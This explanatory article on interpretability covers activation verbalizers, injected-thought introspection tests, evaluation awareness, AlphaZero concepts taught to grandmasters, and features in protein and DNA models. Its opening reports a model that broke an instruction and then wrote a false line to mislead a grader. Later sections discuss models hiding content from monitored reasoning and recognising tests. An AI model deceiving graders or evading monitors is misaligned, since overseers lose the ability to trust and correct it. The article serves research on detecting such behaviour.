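A claim about the model's reasoning can't be looked up, and its recurrence across descriptions is weaker evidence, because nearby activations have much in common and a verbalizer that misreads one may misread the next in the same way. The verbalizer could also infer a motive that the model never represented. In training, Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code saying it had used none. According to the descriptions, the line was meant to mislead a grader. A person reading the code might well guess the same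 motive, and the verbalizer may also have guessed it. Linear probes are far less capable of this kind of guessing.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, instead of giving the whole description one reconstruction score. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the errors during training by using a judge model, for the last 50 rounds, to reward claims the text showed to be true and penalise those it showed to be false. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, but less likely to mention concepts the researchers had added to the activations. When the judge was used throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is rarely false.

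### Asking the model directly

Asking a model what it is thinking would take much less work, but models are trained on many human accounts of introspection and can produce one whether or not it reflects anything inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by putting a known concept into the model's activations before asking.

Lindsey made a direction for each of 50 random words, using the same subtraction that Gurnee and colleagues used for their concept vectors. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it noticed anything, and added one of these directions while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "ocean"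 for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose right answer was no, so its successes were not simply due to a greater tendency to say yes.

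Several other versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, often claimed to detect thoughts that were not there. Models trained only to predict text did too, and none of them did better than chance overall. When Lindsey injected random directions into Opus 4.1 at a higher strength, it reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no apparent pattern.

The failures show that a denial can't be taken at face value. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything in one reply, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Opus 4.1 also depended on having the experiment explained to it. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself.

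The two methods make different mistakes. Opus 4.1 missed most injected concepts but raised no false alarms, whereas a verbalizer describes every activation it receives and gets many details wrong. A model asked a follow-up question can also reread the whole conversation and notice signs of a test that it missed earlier, while a verbalizer has only one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a deceptive model might lie when asked, and speculate that a verbalizer would not, because it is rewarded for reconstructing the activation.

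### Why unspoken awareness matters more in newer models

Much current monitoring relies on what models write as they work. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to.

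In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. Considering the question is weaker than believing that the answer is yes, and the figure comes from a different model and measure than the 26% for Opus 4.6. Still, such a high rate makes it hard to test whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour, because the obvious method is to compare episodes with and without suspicion, and only about four in a hundred would be without it.

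Natural language autoencoders could reveal some of what written reasoning no longer shows, but running them on everything would take too much computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped to reveal when Qwen had made up a result, because signs of the invention were present throughout the passage, but it made secret words harder to recover, because they showed up mainly at the start of a reply.

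For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator model with interpretability tools review transcripts from its behavioural audit. In 43% of them, the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. One way to find out is to steer a model away from evaluation awareness and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 in this way on nine alignment tests. On the three tests where the descriptions showed appreciable awareness without steering, the descriptions showed less of it as the steering grew stronger.

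## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

The methods described so far look for concepts that people already have, such as fear, truth or being tested. It is harder to find out whether a network holds a concept that experts lack, and whether they can learn it from the network. The most complete attempt used AlphaZero, a chess-playing program from the AI company DeepMind that is not a language model. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Researchers can compare its play with centuries of recorded human games, and the results of games show which ideas work.

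AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore continuations and choose a move.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first asked whether the network had learned human concepts on its own. They defined each concept as a function that computes a value from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. Some of these functions came from Stockfish, a chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. They trained linear probes to predict the functions' values from AlphaZero's activations at every layer and at many stages of its training.

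Many of the concepts became decodable as AlphaZero trained. The probes often did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read. For many concepts, probe accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result from the difference between the two sides' pieces alone. During training, the weight of each piece settled close to the value beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen.

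They learned less from the probes about the second half of the network. Probe accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through its 20 blocks of layers, and most of the patterns that a label-free method found in later layers remained unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) similarly report that human concepts could be decoded with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, but with only 50–65% accuracy in its deeper layers. The later layers might hold concepts that people lack, or they might only be using familiar concepts to choose a move.

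### Machine knowledge minus human knowledge

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned and humans had not. They call this set M−H, meaning machine knowledge (M) minus human knowledge (H). Their standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators and turned out to be exceptionally strong.

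Schut and colleagues count knowledge as superhuman if people do not have it, or if it is a new way of reasoning with what people do have. They exclude the advantage a program gets simply by calculating more moves ahead. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and includes nothing irrelevant, and they assume that AlphaZero represents it as a direction.

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers compared two versions of it that were already very good and kept positions from its games where the two preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker one.

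### Concept vectors from better and worse lines of play

For each position, AlphaZero's search provides a best line, which is the sequence of moves it expects from both sides, and several worse lines that it rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains why AlphaZero prefers the best line. The concept should then be more strongly present along the best line than along a worse one, or less strongly present if the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece.

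Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation after t moves of the best line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse one. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Minimising that sum sets most of the numbers to zero, which is how the method tries to exclude irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

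As printed, the conditions also allow a v made entirely of zeros, so a working version needs a minimum margin. Suppose the best line must score at least 1 more than the worse line at each step, and activations have three numbers. After one move, the best line gives (3, 1, 0) and the worse line (1, 0, 0). After two moves, they give (4, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 1). The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (0.5, 0, 0). It scores the best line 1.5 against 0.5 after one move, and 2 against 1 after two. The second and third numbers also differ between the lines, but this vector gives them zero weight.

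The researchers added further conditions by also letting worse lines branch off from later points in the best line. They applied the method to two layers. To choose them, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. At layer 19, the last one before the network splits into its two outputs, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The gap was smaller at the layer that produces move probabilities, where AlphaZero's games covered 6,771 and the human games 6,544.

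Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. The same count on the raw boards was slightly higher for the human games, so the gap does not come from greater variety in the positions themselves. But the network had trained only on AlphaZero's games, so it may draw finer distinctions among the kinds of position it has seen most often, whether or not those distinctions amount to knowledge.

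### The teachability filter

An activation at layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, and the lines of play from one position impose far fewer conditions than that. Almost any position will therefore produce a vector, but many of these vectors have no meaning beyond the position they came from. The first filter removes vectors that do not help another network play.

For each candidate vector, the researchers searched for other positions where it separated the best line from a worse one, and called these positions prototypes. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but had the same top move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, then measured how often the two versions' top moves matched on prototypes held out of training. For comparison, they trained another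 student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students that trained on prototypes improved much more than those that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played new prototypes as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes were evidently good training material in general, so some of what the students learned from them was not specific to one concept.

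### The novelty filter

The second filter tests whether a concept belongs to AlphaZero's games more than to human ones. Schut and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the activations from each set of games. They then rebuilt the concept vector from the first k directions of each set and compared the errors:

novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

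where each error is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. Suppose the concept vector is (3, 4) and k is 1. If the main human direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is 16. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0, 1), the best reconstruction is (0, 4) and the error is 9. The novelty score is 7. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

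The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The novelty test is the weaker of the two filters. The candidate vectors came from AlphaZero's play, so they would tend to fit the directions of AlphaZero's games whether or not humans knew the idea. The test also measures what appears in human games, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely have had a chance to play it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any complex new concept will resemble known ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage, but argue that it can still be new in how it applies to particular positions.

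### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White has a natural ninth move, bishop to e3, which brings out a piece and helps control the centre. A grandmaster in the study chose this move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which gives the same position as the natural move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

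That small difference makes a queen sacrifice work. In AlphaZero's line, White soon gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White then keeps bringing out pieces, with no immediate win. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn in front of its own king to open the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that in both positions AlphaZero uses the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of its pieces. They concede that exactly what the positions have in common may not be clear. A graph relating the new concept to named ones linked it to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but this only slightly narrows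 down what the concept is.

### Four grandmasters before and after

The final test was whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four had held world titles of some kind, and Kramnik had co-authored the probing study.

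Each player received three or four concepts, different from the other players', with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose a move for each position and explained their thinking. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the lines it had calculated. The third phase tested them on new positions for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. The players had little time to spare, so the researchers gave them a fixed time to learn the concepts. Schut and colleagues think unlimited time might have led to deeper insights.

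| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four players improved, but the first player accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. If the answers were independent, an overall gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. They were not fully independent, since the same player answered several puzzles on the same concept.

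Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. On the concept with the bishop move, the player went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems to be a mistake. With eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to a gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error of the average cannot be below about 0.32. The average is still more than twice that minimum, so the evidence for some improvement is fair, but much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

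Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger study. They gave each player different concepts, so as to cover more of them, because they could not predict which ones people would be able to learn. Any improvement on a concept was therefore measured in only one player, using four puzzles before the teaching and four after.

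### Improvement without a control group

Some of the improvement may have come from learning what the test was like. The researchers had selected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the natural move was wrong far more often than in an ordinary game. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player could decide to distrust the first move that came to mind. That alone might raise the player's score on new puzzles, whatever concept they illustrated.

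Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that top players are harder to prime than weaker players because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas, though they say the size of the effect is unclear. This argument helps only a little, because grandmasters also have to judge how often a surprising move is worth the risk, and the second phase gave them new information about that.

Some of the student networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, but the grandmasters had no such control. Adding a similar one for people would not require more grandmasters. Each player could take a test on four concepts, study AlphaZero's lines for two of them, and then take a second test on all four. General priming should raise scores on all four concepts, whereas learning should mainly raise scores on the two the player studied. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*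 (2025) describes another design, for teaching forks and pins, two basic chess tactics. Some learners saw only the recommended moves, some also received a placebo explanation, and some received a useful one.

A control would also show whether the concept vectors add anything to ordinary study with an engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found human Go players had improved because of the creative moves of superhuman programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, professionals kept more of the board unsettled at once, as neural engines do. They had trained with those engines without anyone extracting concepts for them. The trend had begun around 2008, when early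 search-based programs appeared, so AlphaGo cannot be its only cause.

A related problem is that answers were scored by whether they matched AlphaZero's, though some puzzles had more than one good move. McGrath and colleagues had found that the moves AlphaZero favours can vary between training runs even where experts see no difference in quality. In one well-known opening, one run gave a particular reply a probability of 92.8% and another gave it 5.5%, although many players today consider it and the main alternative equally good. A grandmaster's score could therefore rise partly because the player had learned which of several equally good moves AlphaZero tends to choose. Scoring each move by how much it improves the expected result would avoid this.

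### A missing concept or weaker calculation

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the concepts were new to the players. Every grandmaster knows that provoking a weakness in the opponent's pawns can be useful. In the position with the bishop, the hard part is seeing that a pawn on h6 rather than h7 will turn a losing queen sacrifice into a good one several moves later. A player may notice the idea but reject it after miscalculating one of the lines. AlphaZero's advantage would then be the computing power that Schut and colleagues had meant to set aside.

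This explains the low scores in the first phase well, but the rise less well. Reading the solutions to a dozen or so puzzles should not make a world-class player calculate noticeably better, and weak calculation should have lowered both scores by about the same amount. The student networks are also evidence against it. The researchers trained and tested them on their immediate choice of move, without search, and the networks still improved on new positions. So a network can recognise at least some of these moves from patterns in the position, though this doesn't show that a person can.

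Calculation and concepts are also hard to separate in practice, because a concept helps a player decide which lines to calculate. A grandmaster who has learned that a slight pawn weakness can justify giving up the queen will examine a line that another player would dismiss. To find out which one players lacked, researchers could show them the critical line before any teaching and ask them only to judge the final position. Players who judged it correctly probably had the idea already and lacked only the calculation.

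In the Go study, human error rates in balanced positions rose through the later middle game as fights accumulated, while those of a group of engines seemed to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still handle them less well than engines do.

### Whether anything was transferred in words

The grandmasters received neither descriptions of the concepts nor labels showing which puzzles belonged together. The method produces a vector and a set of positions, and Schut and colleagues avoided written explanations because a bad one could have spoiled the test. To learn a concept as such, a player would have had to work out that about a dozen positions contained three or four ideas, and which positions shared each one.

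Chess coaches commonly teach a theme by setting puzzles on it, and a player can have a skill without being able to describe it. But the student usually knows the theme, and the coach can check whether the student has understood it. In this study, only the researchers described the concepts, and they warned that their wording might not be accurate. The players' comments show that they understood and admired particular plans, including an idea one of them called "not natural", but in these comments they did not state a principle that covers several positions.

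The scores therefore indicate that studying AlphaZero's lines probably helped these players find similar moves, but they do not show that any player acquired the concept that a given vector represents. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person who has studied a machine concept predicts whether it applies to new cases. A grandmaster could sort unfamiliar positions into those where the vector separates the best line from a worse one and those where it does not. If the grandmaster found good moves but could not sort the positions, that would suggest they had learned something more general.

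Schut and colleagues say a truly novel concept may need a new word. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would help them learn why their first choice fails.

### What the test would need for a language model

Schut and colleagues think their method could form a framework for other systems, but they did not try it on any. The method needs better and worse attempts at the same task. In chess, AlphaZero's search supplies these, and the rules decide who wins. Most of what a language model writes has no score. An automatic checker could separate good programs and formal proofs from bad ones, and laboratory experiments could do the same for attempts in biology. For legal or political advice, researchers would probably have to rely on people's ratings. A vector fitted to those ratings might represent whatever the raters find convincing,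 and the raters would tend to give low ratings to ideas they did not understand.

The novelty filter would be harder still to adapt. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its games and human games had separate origins. A language model learns from a large share of what people have written, and its text is largely modelled on theirs, so comparing the two would reveal little about what people do not know. An idea that looked new might also come from an obscure paper in the training data. Researchers could instead compare the model before and after training on automatically scored problems, and look for directions that appear only afterwards. They would still have to choose experts and test them first to show that the experts lacked the idea.

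The teachability filter would carry over more easily, since developers can save earlier versions of a model to use as students. But the student's score measures agreement with its teacher. That was acceptable in chess because AlphaZero was already known from its results to play better than the student. A language model could teach a common misconception as efficiently as a fact, so the students would also need a test that doesn't depend on the teacher.

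Language models have an advantage over AlphaZero because they can explain things. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) applies the M−H picture to language models and proposes new words for concepts that only machines have. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers added new tokens to a model and trained only those tokens, each to stand for a concept such as answering in a single sentence. They then asked the model what each token meant and tested its English description by putting it in a prompt in place of the token. The description often had the same effect as the token, but not always.

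A description can pass that check and still teach a person nothing. According to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), one model gave "lack" as a synonym for the token that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" made its replies much shorter, although few people would guess that meaning from the word. The researchers could see what "lack" referred to because they had chosen the concept. With a concept that nobody had chosen, they would have to test whether people who studied the explanation solved new problems better than people who studied an equally long explanation of something else.

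## Biological knowledge found inside protein and DNA models

Biologists can test an idea from a model in a laboratory or on new patients, and they still have plenty to discover. For example, proteins contain short recurring patterns, called motifs, that do particular jobs such as binding another molecule. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database listed only about 350 motifs in 2025, and identifying each one takes a lot of work.

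A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. ESM-2, a protein language model, treats each letter as a token. Its developers trained it by hiding some letters and having it predict them from the rest. To do this well, the model has to pick up regularities left by evolution, such as an amino acid that stays the same in nearly every member of a protein family. ESM-2 can't describe these regularities in words, because its input and output consist only of amino acids.

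### Matching features to a protein database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features without using labels, to a small version of ESM-2. This version has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers. They trained the autoencoders on activations from 5 million proteins and got 10,240 features per layer.

To find out what the features respond to, the researchers used Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked the known parts of proteins. They took 50,000 proteins and 433 kinds of annotation, which they call concepts, such as binding sites and domains (sections of a protein with their own structure or function). For each feature and concept, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the annotation.

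The usual F1 score doesn't work well here because features are often more specific than annotations, which lowers recall, the share of annotated amino acids that a feature catches. One feature is active on just two amino acids in an enzyme domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires in the wrong place, but its recall is 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain:

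precision = correctly flagged amino acids / all flagged amino acids

recall = domains with at least one correctly flagged amino acid / all domains

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The enzyme feature flagged two amino acids in each of these domains in the test, so its recall and F1 both became 1. A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on each half of the proteins, which removes most chance matches.

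In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The features covered up to 143 different concepts and the neurons 15. Simon and Zou consider the difference strong evidence of superposition, but it is weaker than it appears. By "neurons" they mean the 320 numbers in an activation, which would not necessarily line up with concepts even in a model without superposition. A space of 320 numbers has room for 143 directions at right angles, so that many concepts could be represented without superposition. The autoencoder also had 32 times as many features as there were neurons. At best, about 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons matched a concept.

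Their control for the dead salmon problem is more convincing. They shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new autoencoders on the scrambled model, and repeated the search. Hundreds of the new features each tracked a single kind of amino acid, which can be read from any record of the input, but none matched the more complex biological concepts. The original model's matches to those concepts must therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

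A match can still give a feature the wrong name. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of one family of bacterial receptors. One, with an F1 of 0.998, was specific to that family. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, also responded to barrel shapes in other proteins, so "barrel" would have been a better label.

There is also some evidence that the model uses its features. Collagen, the main protein in connective tissue, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Simon and Zou found features for this pattern and increased their activation at a single glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three positions along. When they instead increased the activation of features for glycine in general, the prediction changed only at the altered position.

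### From an active feature to a missing annotation

When a feature activates on a protein that lacks the matching annotation, either the feature or the database is wrong. One of Simon and Zou's features is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the exception, the sequence around the active position closely resembled the labelled motifs, and a second database, InterPro, recorded a Nudix motif in the same protein. Another feature revealed a missing label for a domain found in protein-cutting enzymes, and other databases confirmed that the domain was present.

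These cases show that researchers can use a feature to correct a database, but biologists already had the information elsewhere. In a third case, Simon and Zou used a feature to propose binding sites in enzymes that have none on record. The feature is active in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these enzymes, Swiss-Prot records that a sugar-carrying molecule and magnesium bind right next to the amino acids that activate the feature. Simon and Zou proposed sites at the corresponding positions in related enzymes, but they say the proposal still needs validation.

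Most features matched nothing in Swiss-Prot, and some of these might represent unknown motifs. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features from examples, then use each description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.72. However, Claude also saw background information about each protein, so it could have done fairly well by recognising protein families. One description was of a coiled structure that biologists already have a name for but Swiss-Prot does not annotate, so a feature without a match is not necessarily a discovery. Simon and Zou also trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one that best matched Swiss-Prot, which favoured known biology.

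Laboratory data provide a check that doesn't depend on existing labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with results from deep mutational scanning, in which experimenters make many mutations in a protein and measure how well each version works. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions, although the features were trained without these measurements. This supports the features as a group, but all of them already matched known annotations.

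*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to proposing something new. It describes features in a model trained to predict how much heat a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, can withstand. Some features pointed to known stabilising parts, and others to amino acids that nobody had characterised. Experts still had to interpret the features by hand. Experimenters could test whether one of those amino acids affects stability by replacing it and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds.

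### Known biology and new candidates in Evo 2

Evo 2, built by the nonprofit Arc Institute, predicts DNA one letter at a time. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, it learned from 9 trillion letters from all the major branches of life. Arc worked with Goodfire to look for features in the model. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the team trained autoencoders on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 of 32, where the features looked most interesting to biologists.

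Nearly all the features the researchers describe match concepts already in textbooks. Some are active on the stretches of DNA that encode proteins, others on genes for certain RNA molecules, and others on DNA whose protein product will fold into a spiral or a sheet. It is still impressive that a model trained on unlabelled DNA represents these things. The researchers also applied known concepts to a new genome by using features for the parts of human genes to label the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

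The best candidate for new information is a feature for prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It was active in some places where a standard tool had found no virus, and nearby genes were of kinds that prophages often carry. It was also active on spacers, snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store as part of their immune system. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, which they took as a sign that Evo 2 had not simply memorised viral sequences. But a scrambled spacer no longer contains a virus's sequence, so the feature may partly respond to the surrounding DNA.

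In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. In language models, too, a trained classifier detects a known concept better than an autoencoder feature does.

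In the same study, at least two of the tested models flagged 305 regions that were not among the verified prophages. The researchers reviewed the genes in each region by hand and judged only 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest had only a weak viral signal or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. The 22 are useful additions to the record, but they came from comparing many models' classifiers, so they can't be credited to Evo 2's feature.

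### A candidate marker for Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious claim of a discovery made by reading a biological model concerns Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described a study of a model called Pleiades. Goodfire and Prima Mente wrote the report together. Goodfire supplied the method and Prima Mente the model, so both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

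When cells die, fragments of their DNA end up in the blood. Each fragment can carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active and that differ between cell types. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains why fragments also differ in length. In the cell, DNA winds around protein spools, which protect it from the enzymes that cut it up. About 147 letters of DNA wrap around each spool and about 20 more sit beside it, so the most common fragment length in blood is about 167 letters.

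Pleiades has 7 billion parameters in its largest version and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a letter of DNA or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a second network on top of it. This network combines the activations for DNA fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, then combines those summaries into one prediction for the patient. Its training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The test data came from 25 people in a separate study called OPTIMA.

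Pleiades seems to predict Alzheimer's mainly from the length of DNA fragments. The researchers had expected it to rely mainly on methylation, which earlier work had linked to the disease. Linear probes could read both properties from the activations but couldn't show which one the prediction depended on, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

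The researchers then built a detector that does not use Pleiades. They computed seven statistics about fragment length, such as the median and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 features. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 features that were useful in at least 90% of the samples. A logistic regression on those 11 features became the candidate marker.

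### The evidence a discovery needs

A claim like this counts as a discovery about the disease only if the model predicts the disease well in people who were not in its training data, and a factor that humans can understand explains those predictions. That factor must also predict the disease without the model, and continue to do so in new data.

The evidence that Pleiades predicts well comes mostly from its developer. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports high accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. *BioByte 146*, from the newsletter Decoding Bio, gives an area under the curve of about 0.82 to 0.83 for Alzheimer's. The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

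The evidence that fragment length explains the predictions is reasonable but indirect. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it only estimates the effect of removing a feature entirely. A better test would remove the nine features and measure the drop in accuracy, then keep only those nine and measure what accuracy remains. The features may also carry other information correlated with length, such as the kind of cell a fragment came from.

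The 11-number detector shows that length is informative without Pleiades. In the 25 people from OPTIMA, it scored 0.78. The same procedure scored 0.55 with methylation statistics and 0.54 with estimates of which cells the DNA came from. Combining all three kinds of information gave 0.84. The marker therefore seems to retain most of the full model's accuracy, although the marker's score and the full model's may not come from the same people. Even if they do, similar scores would not show that the marker and Pleiades agree about each patient.

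The test in new people is the weakest part because it included only 25 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the marker's accuracy runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the marker could be anything from barely useful to excellent. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by 0.08. The interval for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps with the marker's, so the test doesn't show which is better.

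Goodfire also tested the final detector on people with Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, which the company interprets as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. That is possible, but a detector that had learned an incidental feature of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's samples collected elsewhere.

### Other explanations and the lack of outside confirmation

This kind of accident is a real possibility, because many things besides Alzheimer's affect fragment length. *Liquid Biopsy in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of blood tests for cancer, lists age, inflammation and the spread of mutated blood cells among these. Matching patients and controls by age protects the Oxford data from the effect of age, and the OPTIMA data need the same matching. Goodfire acknowledges that length might track a confounder instead of the disease, and says the two groups differed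 mainly in age and method of diagnosis, along with any differences in how the samples were collected or sequenced.

Other research suggests methylation could still be useful for detecting Alzheimer's. *Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer’s and other neurodegenerative conditions* used methylation to identify DNA from dying brain cells and found more of it in 35 people with Alzheimer's than in healthy people. But the study's patients, including those with other brain diseases, were on average almost eight years older than the controls. *MethConvTransformer* (2026) reports that findings about blood methylation in Alzheimer's have been hard to replicate across groups of people. Goodfire's low score for methylation is consistent with that difficulty. Findings about fragment length could also prove hard to replicate once researchers have tested them in as many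 groups.

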